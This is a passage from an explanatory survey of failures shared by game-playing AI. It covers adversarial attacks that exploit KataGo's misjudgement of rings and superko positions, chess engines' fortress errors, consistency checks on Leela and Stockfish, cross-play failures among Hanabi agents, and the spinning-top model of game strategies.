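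This explains why each adversary finds a different variant. Once it finds one that works, further training does little to push it towards others. Tseng and colleagues note that the outcome depends heavily on the starting point, the sequence of opponents and possibly chance. Most of their adversaries began from one that already attacked rings, which gave them a head start towards another cyclic attack. The new adversary that won 81 per cent started more independently, from an early version that had not yet found the ring attack, and still ended up capturing rings. In this small set of runs, adversaries seem to converge on the same weakness, but how they exploit it seems to depend on the circumstances of their training.

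### The gift weakness

Tseng and colleagues started another adversary from the same early version and trained it against the December 2023 KataGo network. It learned a different strategy, winning 91 per cent of its games at 512 visits without capturing rings.

The attack uses the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo adds a stone beside one of its own, and the adversary captures both. KataGo needs to capture one stone in return, but the rule forbids this because it would recreate the position from before KataGo added its stone. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

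KataGo trained under superko rules and has an input that marks the moves they forbid. But Wu found that changing the superko rule hardly changed the network's predictions in these positions. He explains that the same shape is common in ordinary games, where it is harmless because the moves come in a different order. The rule almost never matters there, so the network probably learned to ignore it.

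A gift plays out in only two or three moves, so search corrects a misjudged gift more easily than a misjudged ring. The attack becomes much less effective when KataGo has more visits. Wu also found that older KataGo networks misjudge these positions, which makes it unlikely that training on rings created the weakness. After KataGo's developers added examples to the training data, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

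Nobody has reported testing ELF OpenGo or Leela Zero on these positions, so the gift may be specific to KataGo. But it shows that a rule that is almost always right can lead to a serious mistake in positions without rings too, which is further evidence that rare cases are a general problem for self-play.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has since switched to transformers. In July 2026, the project released its first official version that supports them, describing them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. Self-play began using transformers in late August, and by November one was the strongest reliably rated network on KataGo's training site. In 2024, by contrast, Tseng and colleagues found that their transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker for the same amount of computation.

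The site has no information on how the new networks handle rings. Its ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which would not reveal a weakness they all share. Tseng and colleagues' strongest attack on KataGo was against the May 2024 network, so its win rates do not measure how often an adversary would beat the 2026 networks.

In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the rings it used to get wrong, because the developers added many examples by hand. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, since a sufficiently unusual combination of ring, eyes and liberties can cause an error. Ke Jie's claim that people can still beat the strongest engines is consistent with this but adds little evidence.

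An attack on the new networks would test whether this training works better with a transformer. It would be less useful for showing whether separate engines develop the blind spot independently. KataGo switched to transformers for self-play only after training the first ones, so those must have learned from other networks' games. Tseng and colleagues' transformer, which trained only on transformer games, is still the better evidence on that question.

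### Two concepts of liberties

Wu's explanation also became part of a dispute about the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that some concepts fit the structure of the world so well that many different learners will arrive at them. In a strong version, these concepts act as attractors, so a learner that starts with a concept slightly different from "tree", for example, will reach the usual one with further learning.

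Liberties seem a good test, because the rules define them exactly and every capture depends on them. But if Wu is right, several engines have learned a concept that agrees with liberties in nearly every game and fails on rings. One commenter in the 2023 discussion argued that this counts against the strong version of the hypothesis. The engines came close to the correct concept, but the small remaining difference let an amateur beat them.

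Wu replied that there are two simple concepts for a network to learn. The first is the one in the rules. For a group G,

liberties(G) = the number of different empty points next to at least one stone of G.

The second is a procedure that starts from any stone s and moves outwards:

count(s, p) = e(s) + Σ count(t, s), summed over the neighbouring stones t of the same colour, except p.

Here e(s) is the number of empty points next to s, and p is the stone the count just came from. Leaving out p keeps the count from going straight back. With a correction for empty points that touch the group in several places, the procedure gives the same answer as the first definition on a group without loops. On a ring, it can return to the starting stone from the other side and count everything again.

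A programmer can fix the procedure by storing a list of visited stones, but this makes the program longer and uses more memory. Wu considers the first definition mathematically more elegant, but the second is easier to compute without such a list. The two definitions give different results in hardly any positions from ordinary play, so a network could acquire whichever is even slightly easier to learn.

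On this view, the engines converged on a natural concept, but what counts as natural depends partly on how the learner computes. That makes the hypothesis harder to test. If any shared concept counts as natural, even a wrong one, the hypothesis no longer predicts that networks will learn the concepts people use. Testing it requires an independent way to identify the natural concept before examining the network.

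Training on difficult cases improved KataGo's play against known rings, which gives some support to the view that the engines had almost learned the correct concept and that more such training would bring them closer to it. But after nine rounds of this training, KataGo still failed when an adversary changed the stones inside the ring, so it is doubtful that the extra examples had taught it the definition in the rules.

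Both sides have to rely on Wu's guess about what the networks compute, because nobody has found either procedure in a network. Haoxing Du, who traced how Leela Zero recognises ladders, mentioned that a group of researchers had looked into a problem related to liberty counting but had made little progress.

Human players are not a fair comparison either, because someone explains to them what a liberty is, and they can apply the definition to a ring they have never seen. The code that runs an engine's self-play games also applies the correct definition whenever it removes captured stones. But the network is never given that definition and has to learn it from positions and results, nearly all of which fit the second concept equally well.

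## Fortresses and Penrose positions that chess engines misjudge

Chess engines have trouble with fortresses, a weakness comparable to Go engines' trouble with rings. In a fortress, the weaker side can keep the stronger side's pieces out indefinitely, so the game is a draw even if the stronger side is a queen ahead. Counting material gives the wrong answer here, although it is a good guide in most other positions.

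This error predates self-play. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) describes a 2008 game between the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and Rybka, then the top engine. The pawns had locked the position, so Rybka's extra material was of little use. Rybka avoided a draw by repetition because it was ahead on material, eventually made a bad move, and lost.

### The Penrose position

The physicist Roger Penrose proposed the best-known example to explore how human thinking differs from a computer's. White has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5. Black leads by 33 points to 4 on the beginner's scale, but the position is a draw with White to move.

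All three bishops move on dark squares, while White's king and pawns stand on light ones. If White's king moves only diagonally, it stays on light squares, and the bishops can never give check or capture anything. None of Black's other pieces can move. Black's own king and pawns shut in the queen and rooks, every black pawn has a piece or pawn in front of it, and White's pawn on c6 guards b7, the only empty square next to Black's king. Black therefore can't make a capture or a pawn move, and a player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without either.

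White has seven legal moves. Four move the king to another light square and draw, and the other three are pawn moves that lose. Two of the pawn moves capture a rook, which looks attractive if one counts material, but after White takes the rook on a4, Black's queen recaptures and escapes.

In *Diversifying AI*, Tom Zahavy and colleagues at DeepMind gave this position to a small version of AlphaZero. It assigned every legal move about the same prior probability. It wrongly predicted a win for White before the search and, also wrongly, a loss for White afterwards.

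The team also tried variations on a web version of Stockfish, which is weaker than the full program. Stockfish correctly scored the position as a draw with one of the three bishops, but not with two. It was correct again when three pawns replaced the second bishop, but not when a fourth pawn was added. The team suggests that engines misjudge such positions above some threshold of material. Material cannot fully explain the errors, because a bishop is worth the same as three pawns on the usual scale.

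### Why a longer search may not help

An engine that misjudges a position can often correct itself by looking further ahead. In a fortress, the later positions look much like the first one. Suppose the evaluation function gives every position inside the fortress a score of +7 for the stronger side. Let V_d be the score after a search of d single moves. Then

V_0(s) = 7, and V_d(s) is the maximum or minimum of V_{d−1} over the next positions, which is again 7.

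The score changes only if the search reaches a position that is drawn under the rules. Repetition rarely produces one, because the stronger side can usually choose a different harmless move. The 50-move rule takes 100 single moves to apply, and any pawn move or capture restarts the count. A search of 11 billion positions could look 100 single moves ahead only if it considered an average of about 1.26 moves per turn, since 1.26¹⁰⁰ is about 11 billion.

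People don't need to look that far ahead, because they can see that the bishops will never reach a light square, however long the game lasts.

### Which engines share the error

Zahavy's team collected 53 such positions, called the Penrose set. It contains two positions by Penrose, known fortresses, other blocked positions, and variations with pieces added or removed. An engine passes if its evaluation after search is close enough to the true result.

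With 20 minutes per move, Stockfish 8, which had no neural network, judged 32 per cent of the positions correctly, and Stockfish 15, which had one, judged 57 per cent correctly. Crystal, a modified Stockfish with code for detecting fortresses, reached 58 per cent, and AlphaZero with 100 million visits reached 45 per cent. Of the 53 positions, 46 are draws, so calling every position a draw would score 87 per cent. All four engines must therefore have judged many drawn positions as won or lost.

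Engines with handwritten and learned evaluations, and with both main kinds of search, share the error, but the totals don't show whether they fail on the same positions. Chess players chose or composed the positions to trick computers, and some are extremely artificial, with more than ten bishops on one side. The pass rates are therefore weak evidence of how often engines lose points because of fortresses in ordinary games.

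The team then let the small AlphaZero start half of its self-play games from the puzzle positions, without telling it the answers. Its pass rate on the Penrose set rose from 3.6 to 96.2 per cent. (Elsewhere the paper gives 40.9 per cent for the version not trained on the puzzles, perhaps because it uses two limits for how close an evaluation must be to pass.) The network could therefore learn to judge these positions, but ordinary self-play had not taught it to.

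The learning generalized only narrowly. After training on 36 randomly chosen positions, AlphaZero passed the test on 15 of the other 17, most of which were variations of positions it had seen. When the team instead withheld the position described above and all its variations, it passed on only 2 of 17. After training on rings, KataGo similarly played well against familiar rings but kept losing to new ones.

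### A fortress that divided Leela and Stockfish

In the rapid tournament of the 23rd Computer Chess Championship, a transformer-based version of Leela Chess Zero drew a lost position against Stockfish by building a fortress. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) examine a position from the game in which only Kg7 held the draw. Their largest network, a close relative of the one that played the game, gave Kg7 a prior probability of 92.8 per cent. It estimated a 76.3 per cent chance of a draw, 21.5 per cent of a loss and 2.2 per cent of a win.

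After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish scored the same position as +7, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers estimate that a score of +3 means a more than 99 per cent chance of winning.

In a second game, Leela advanced a pawn to b4 and trapped Stockfish's rook on b3. The large network ranked this move first, with a prior of 37 per cent, and slightly preferred Leela's position. Stockfish's score turned negative only several moves later, although it was searching hundreds of millions of positions. The network's judgement evidently depended on whether the rook could get out. When Monroe and Chalmers removed the white pawn on b2, which made the trap impossible, the prior for the move fell to 4.8 per cent, and the network gave Leela a lower chance of winning even though Leela was now a pawn better off.

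Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found that Stockfish 15.1 had to search about 81,000 positions to play as well as Leela did with 400. Leela's large network can spend far more computation on recognising that a position is blocked, while Stockfish relies on its search, which is least useful in a fortress. Stockfish had already trained on Leela's data, so a lack of suitable training data is a less likely explanation.

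The transformer's contribution is less clear. Zahavy's team describes a 2021 study by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, in which the best of several Leela networks still failed on some fortresses after a million visits. Those networks predate Leela's transformers. But Monroe and Chalmers developed the newer network and chose the examples themselves, and they did not test an older network on the same positions. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares a transformer with 191 million weights and a convolutional Leela network with 195 million. The full engine is over 100 Elo points stronger with the transformer. Testing both networks on the same fortresses would show whether the transformer also judges those positions better.

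### Evidence about current engines

The published tests used versions of Stockfish that are now several releases old. Zahavy's team used versions 8 and 15, and Fluri and colleagues used 15.1. Stockfish's developers say version 18 is up to 46 Elo points stronger than version 17. The website *The Future of AI* says version 18 detects fortresses better because it adjusts its evaluations during the search, but the site gives no test results. The AlphaZero figures are also a poor guide to today's Leela, which has a different architecture.

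Recent evidence comes mainly from individual games. In April 2025, Stockfish evaluated its position against Leela as almost certainly won. Leela then gave up its queen on move 47 and reached a fortress with no entry points for Stockfish's queen and rooks. The Spectator Australia reports both the game and Stockfish's victory in the match.

My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) covers a 100-game match that Stockfish won by 35 games to 18, with 47 draws. In one game, Leela had a rook against Stockfish's queen, and Stockfish's evaluation showed a win for some time. According to the summary, very large differences between the two engines' evaluations have become quite rare in these matches.

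*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) reports that players sometimes doubted engine evaluations of closed positions until Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020, which removed almost all of that doubt. The 2025 games suggest that a little doubt is still justified, though they cannot show how often the current versions fail. Zahavy's paper prints its positions, so anyone could run today's engines on them.

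### A group of AlphaZero players with different habits

If fortresses mislead nearly every engine, AlphaZero players with different styles should fail on them together. Zahavy's team trained such players, though their aim was to see whether a varied group solves more puzzles than a single player.

The main version has ten players in one network, which receives the player's number as an extra input. Player 0 trains only to win. The others also receive a reward for placing their pieces differently:

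r_i = (1 − (‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖ / ℓ₀)³) · φ · (ψ_i − ψ_j).

Here φ records where the pieces stand after a move, ψ_i is its average over player i's games, and j is the player whose average is closest to player i's. When the averages are less than ℓ₀ apart, the reward favours placements more typical of i than of j. The reward is zero at ℓ₀, and beyond that it pulls the players back together, which keeps them from playing badly just to be different.

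The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. Hard Talkchess contains 200 puzzles that have been difficult for engines over the years. The smaller version has five players and used a million visits, while the full version used 100 million.

| Player | Hard Talkchess, smaller version | Hard Talkchess, full version | Penrose set, smaller version | Penrose set, full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
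| Ordinary AlphaZero | 32.4 | 66.0 | 40.9 | 45.3 |
| Player 0 alone | 49.6 | 68.4 | 40.9 | 50.3 |
| Group, with a rule that picks one player | 60.2 | 77.6 | 41.5 | 49.7 |
| Group, if any player succeeds | 69.0 | 84.2 | 43.4 | 54.7 |

The smaller group solved twice as many Hard Talkchess puzzles as ordinary AlphaZero, but only if a puzzle counts as solved when any of the five players finds the answer. Someone who doesn't know the solution cannot tell which player to trust, but when a rule based on the search results picked the player, the group still solved 60.2 per cent. Variety within the group explains only part of the gain, because player 0 alone was already much better than ordinary AlphaZero.

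The rise from 49.6 to 69.0 per cent is better evidence that a player's failures depend on its own habits. Extra attempts could also raise the score, so in a test on a different collection of puzzles, the team let the best player search each puzzle several times. The varied group still solved more puzzles than that player did.

On the smaller version of the Penrose set, by contrast, the whole group passed only 2.5 percentage points more positions than player 0 did. The players' differences in play thus led them to miss different moves, but hardly changed which fortresses they misjudged. This suggests that the fortress error is closer to convergent and that many other failures are contingent. The comparison is indirect, since the Penrose set tests evaluation and the other set mostly tests the choice of move. The players also share most of their network, so they are far from independent.

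Separate training runs would be better evidence. The team trained ordinary AlphaZero from three seeds and treated each as a player. Together, the three did better than the first seed alone on all five puzzle collections, so chance in training probably affects which puzzles a run fails. But three runs also get three attempts at each puzzle, and the team does not report a control in which a single run searches repeatedly.

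### Different scores for equivalent positions

Some errors are detectable even when nobody knows the correct evaluation. If two positions x and y must have the same value and an engine's estimates differ by δ, then at least one estimate is wrong by δ/2 or more. Fluri and colleagues used this to test Leela and Stockfish in four ways:

- Swapping the two sides' positions, so that White has Black's set-up and Black has White's, should not change the evaluation.
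- Rotating or reflecting the board should not change it either if there are no pawns and nobody can castle.
- If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after that move.
- Playing the engine's own recommended move should leave the evaluation about the same.

Each check used 400,000 positions from master games, except the second, which used 200,000 generated positions without pawns. Evaluations run from −1 to +1. The table gives the share of cases in which the two evaluations differed by more than the stated amount.

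| Check | Leela, over 0.05 | Leela, over 0.5 | Stockfish, over 0.05 | Stockfish, over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides swapped | 0.4% | under 0.01% | 25.0% | 0.9% |
| Board rotated or reflected | 20.2% | 0.09% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.01% | 11.1% | 0.8% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.03% | 25.6% | 1.1% |

Fluri and colleagues warn against comparing the two engines' figures directly. Stockfish outputs a certain win once its advantage is large enough, while Leela does so only when it has found a forced checkmate. This inflates Stockfish's differences.

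Leela almost always gives a position the same score when the sides are swapped, probably because of how the board is fed to the network. Monroe and colleagues explain that their networks always receive the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so swapping the sides hardly changes the input. Leela has no similar safeguard when the board is rotated. Nearly all training positions contain pawns, which move in only one direction, so training does little to teach the network that rotation sometimes makes no difference.

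Large errors are rare but can be serious. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended Re8. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could force mate. Raising the search from 400 to 3,200 visits reduced such failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that searched for rotated positions with inconsistent scores found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

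These checks would miss many fortress errors, because an engine that wrongly scores both a fortress and its mirror image as +7 is still consistent. The results are from 2023, and later work of this kind, such as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), has applied the checks to language models.

### Solutions that Leela's last layers discard

Leela's network can also find the right move and then reject it, as in the forgotten puzzles described earlier, even though its look-ahead works normally there. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* identifies 8,648 of these puzzles by passing each layer's activations directly to the part of the network that produces the policy prior, which shows the move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer.

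The solution involves a sacrifice in 87 per cent of these puzzles, and in 68 per cent the network chooses a quiet move instead. In 97 per cent of cases, the network's own value estimate is higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. The researchers therefore suspected that the last layers favour safe play.

To test this, they shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On an ordinary collection of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more and failed on 129 it had previously solved. Random shifts helped much less. This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the error. But the shifted network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so part of the gain may come from making the network more aggressive, which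 suits puzzles in general.

When the researchers ran Leela's usual self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of the visits on average, so the training target does not explain the mistake. The network would have learned the right answer if these positions had come up in training, but they probably never did. The full engine also corrects the mistake given enough search, so it matters less in play than a misjudged fortress.

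The process that makes the network discard these solutions usually improves its play. Without search, the complete network is about 600 Elo points stronger than it would be without its last layer. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, found a similar trade-off in a newer Leela network. In 71 per cent of the puzzles that it failed, the solution was its second choice. Training the network further on puzzles alone improved its puzzle solving more than any other method they tried, but made it about 260 Elo points weaker in games.

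## Hanabi agents that score well alone and fail together

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, separate training runs of the same program can score almost the maximum when playing with copies of themselves and almost nothing when playing with each other. Two AlphaZero runs can play chess against each other without difficulty even if they answer the Ruy Lopez differently. Hanabi's objective is as clear as that of chess, so a clear objective does not by itself make independent runs compatible.

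### Hidden cards and limited hints

Hanabi has cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The players build one stack per colour in ascending order and share a single score of up to 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. A player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited number of tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or number and points out all the matching cards in a partner's hand. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order, and the game ends early if it loses all three.

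Partners can convey more with scarce hints by giving them extra meanings. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play their leftmost card. Only someone who already knows this convention could understand the hint. Other conventions are easier to guess. In an example from *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), the red 1 and 2 are on the table and a partner has just drawn the red 3. The other player hints "3", and the partner plays the card, assuming it is red.

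### Scores alone and together

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 two-player agents by self-play, then tested them in cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 with each other. In one pair, the first agent named a certain colour to make its partner discard its first card, but the partner took this as a signal to play its second card.

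The 12 agents came from four network designs with three seeds each, so some pairs differed in design as well as seed. Another self-play agent in the study scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with partners that differed only in seed, but the team had picked it for its good cross-play.

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, changing only the seed between four runs of a standard algorithm. The runs averaged 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With four players, the averages were 24.59 and 0.31, probably because one player with different conventions can spoil the game for the rest.

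Clashing conventions may explain only part of the loss. Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* that an unfamiliar partner is likely to lead an agent into situations it never met in training.

### Why chess engines can choose freely

In a two-player zero-sum game, as Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, explains, every optimal strategy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent. Suppose White can choose between two plans, with these results for White:

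| | Black defends correctly | Black makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 1 |
| Plan B | 0 | 0 |

Both plans guarantee a draw, so both are optimal. But only plan A punishes the mistake, so a run that learns plan A and one that learns plan B may get different results against weaker players.

Optimal strategies also remain interchangeable when both sides have several. Let u(a, x) be White's result when White uses strategy a and Black uses x. Suppose one run has learned the pair (a, x) and another (b, y), and that neither player in either pair can do better by changing strategy alone. Then

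u(a, x) ≥ u(b, x) ≥ u(b, y) ≥ u(a, y) ≥ u(a, x).

The first and third steps hold because White cannot gain by switching, and the second and fourth because Black cannot. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all four results are equal. White's strategy from one run therefore does as well against Black's strategy from the other run as it does against Black's strategy from its own.

Real engines, including KataGo, fall short of optimal play, so the proof does not strictly apply to them.

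### Two good conventions that clash

In a cooperative game, both players receive the same score. Forkel and colleagues use a small example in which each player chooses an action without seeing the other's choice. With only the first two actions, the scores are:

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | 2 | −2 |
| Player chooses B | −2 | 2 |

A run that always chooses A scores 2 with its own copy, and so does a run that always chooses B, but the two score −2 with each other. If each run settles on A or B at random, half of all pairs match and the average cross-play score is 0. The earlier proof fails here because the second player now also maximizes the score, which reverses the second and fourth inequalities.

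Hanabi has many more such choices, because swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged. Suppose a run uses the five colours to tell a partner which of their five cards to play. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to match colours to positions, all equally good in self-play. On average, two runs that each pick one at random will agree on the meaning of only one colour.

### Training that removes the choice

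Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, shuffles the colours separately for each player during training. If J is the expected score, training looks for the policy π that maximises

J_OP(π) = average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy and φ is a random relabelling of the colours. A code that depends on particular colours now fails during training.

The full version of Forkel and colleagues' example has a third action, which scores 1 whatever the partner does. Agents trained by self-play avoid it because they can score 2 by matching on A or B. Under Other-Play, which treats A and B as interchangeable labels, those two actions average 0, so the third is best.

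In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the cross-play average from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a task in which the network predicts whether its cards are playable raised it to 22.07. Self-play scores stayed near 24. Other-Play removes only the symmetries its designers specify. One agent used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that still works however the colours are shuffled.

Forkel and colleagues found that changing a single setting in ordinary training can have an even larger effect. Their algorithm rewards the agent for keeping its choices random by adding a bonus of α times the entropy of its move probabilities. When they raised α from 0.01 to 0.05, two-player cross-play rose from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play fell only from 24.51 to 24.48. Four-player cross-play rose from 0.31 to 24.10. The agents always played their most probable move during testing, so the bonus added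 randomness only during training. Strategies that would otherwise differ between training runs can therefore converge without any change to the game or its objective.

The team also proved that, in any cooperative game of this kind, training can settle on only one policy if α is large enough. That policy treats symmetrical options alike, and training reaches it from every starting point. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate table entry for every situation, so it does not directly cover neural networks. The resulting policy is also not always good. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the randomness was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

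Cross-play can also test whether changing the seed is a fair substitute for writing a separate program. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) made 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, changing details such as the network and learning-rate schedule, and trained eight seeds of each. Among the 11 versions that learned to play well enough, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so changing the code added no measurable incompatibility. This gives some support for using repeated seeds, but one team made all the versions, and Other-Play is designed to suppress arbitrary conventions.

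### Common plays and rare plays

A cross-play score doesn't show which conventions two agents share. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured conventions more directly. For every card an agent played, they calculated the probability of failure from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. The convention gap is

Δ = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate.

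A positive gap suggests that the player learned more from the hints than their literal content. But the gap is also positive when partners simply tend to give hints about playable cards.

The agents were trained with off-belief learning. At level 1, agents learn to interpret past actions only literally, and each later level can build conventions on the play of the level before. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that level-1 agents in three-player Hanabi scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play, compared with 23.98 and 17.36 for Other-Play. Giving up conventions lowered their scores with their own copies but raised their scores with agents from other runs.

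By level 5, agents had learned to play a card immediately after a partner named its colour. These plays made up 40.4 per cent of the total. The literal content of the hints implied that 41.1 per cent of these plays would fail, but only 0.8 per cent did.

Fukushima and Puphal compared five training runs at each of levels 2 to 5, examining the ten kinds of play with the largest gaps at each level. For common kinds of play, the gaps typically varied between runs by only 1.5 to 2.9 percentage points beyond sampling noise. All the large differences between runs involved kinds that made up at most 0.87 per cent of plays. For one of these at level 3, the gap ranged from 13.9 to 44.8 points across the five runs. Rare plays affect the average score less, which may be why their gaps depend more on chance during training.

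The agreement on common plays also showed in the scores. The researchers paired agents from different levels between 2 and 5, in all 25 combinations of runs, and each pair of levels averaged between 22.84 and 23.80. But off-belief learning starts every run from the same literal reading of hints. Plain self-play has no such common starting point, so the agreement is evidence about off-belief learning, not about Hanabi agents in general.

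All the levels also lacked a convention that experienced human players teach one another, in which a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different one. Such plays made up 2.64 per cent of human plays after a colour hint, but 0.28 per cent at level 5. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express such a hint. If so, the runs share this gap because of their training method, as is the case with the blind spot that Go engines share.

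### Driving agents that cooperate across seeds

Separately trained agents can also cooperate without any method designed for it. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained simulated cars to imitate human drivers in Boston, then improved them through self-play on maps of Singapore. A car received 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. They did this with five seeds and paired the resulting drivers at 19 stages of training. Average success rates in self-play and cross-play never differed by more than 0.3 percentage points. At the most successful stage, both were 94.3 per cent.

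Wang and colleagues credit the shared human starting point. All the runs began by imitating human drivers, and self-play penalized them for moving far from the imitated policy. But this cannot explain how they agreed on which side of the road to use, because people drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. They agreed because the map includes the direction of traffic, so every run had the same information about which side to use. When the team transferred drivers from Singapore to Boston, the original imitators kept left and one collided head-on with another car. After self-play on the Boston map, the cars in the same scene kept right.

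The task also left few occasions for conventions to clash. Half of the Singapore test scenes had three cars or fewer, and after training only 0.7 per cent of episodes failed because of a collision. Even if unfamiliar partners had doubled that figure, success would have fallen by less than a percentage point. Drivers can also see nearby cars and adjust to them, whereas a Hanabi player often has to act on a hint before finding out what it meant.

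The cars did worse when the surrounding traffic followed recordings of human drivers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of conventions, such as expecting other cars to give way. But the recorded cars could not react, which could cause the same drop. Cars trained from scratch on the Singapore map, without human data, eventually reached their destinations about 99 per cent of the time. Cross-play between several such runs would show whether the map and the reward are enough to make drivers compatible.

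### The spinning-top account

Even in zero-sum games, style can matter when players are far from optimal, because styles may beat one another in a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the strategies in games people enjoy form a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents the number of loops at that strength. It is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to almost everyone, widest in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play.

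"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the middle of the top is extremely wide, meaning that there are very long loops of strategies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. In Go, two players could use their early moves to signal identity numbers, look up in a table which of them should win, and have the other resign. The table can contain any pattern of wins, including a loop. Each player can signal at least 1,000 bits while the result is still open, so Go has a loop of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, though nobody trying to win would use them.

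The claim that the top becomes narrow is based on experiments in which Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 search programs for each board game they studied. The programs varied in strength, and some were designed to lose. Loops were most common at medium strength. But the Go example they examined closely used a 3 by 3 board, and even there the strongest programs formed some loops. The evidence from learned agents is less consistent. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found a strong correlation between strength and the number of loops among DeepMind's StarCraft agents, unlike in Hex.

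The account predicts that as chess and Go engines get stronger, style should matter less and the stronger engine should win more consistently. It does not predict that engines will choose the same moves. Two AlphaZero runs can prefer different replies to the Ruy Lopez without forming a loop, as long as neither reply gives an advantage over the other.

AlphaZero's successive versions fit the prediction, since each clearly beat the one before. The loop in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary and the adversary beats KataGo does not fit if ratings measure height, because it includes one of the strongest engines. Czarnecki and colleagues sort strategies into layers by finding the mixture that no other strategy can beat, removing its members and repeating. If each member of the loop nearly always beats the next, the unbeatable mixture uses each about a third of the time, so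 this method puts the beginner-level adversary in the same layer as KataGo. This result is still consistent with the account, because the narrow tip is near optimal play and KataGo's losses show that it has not reached that level.
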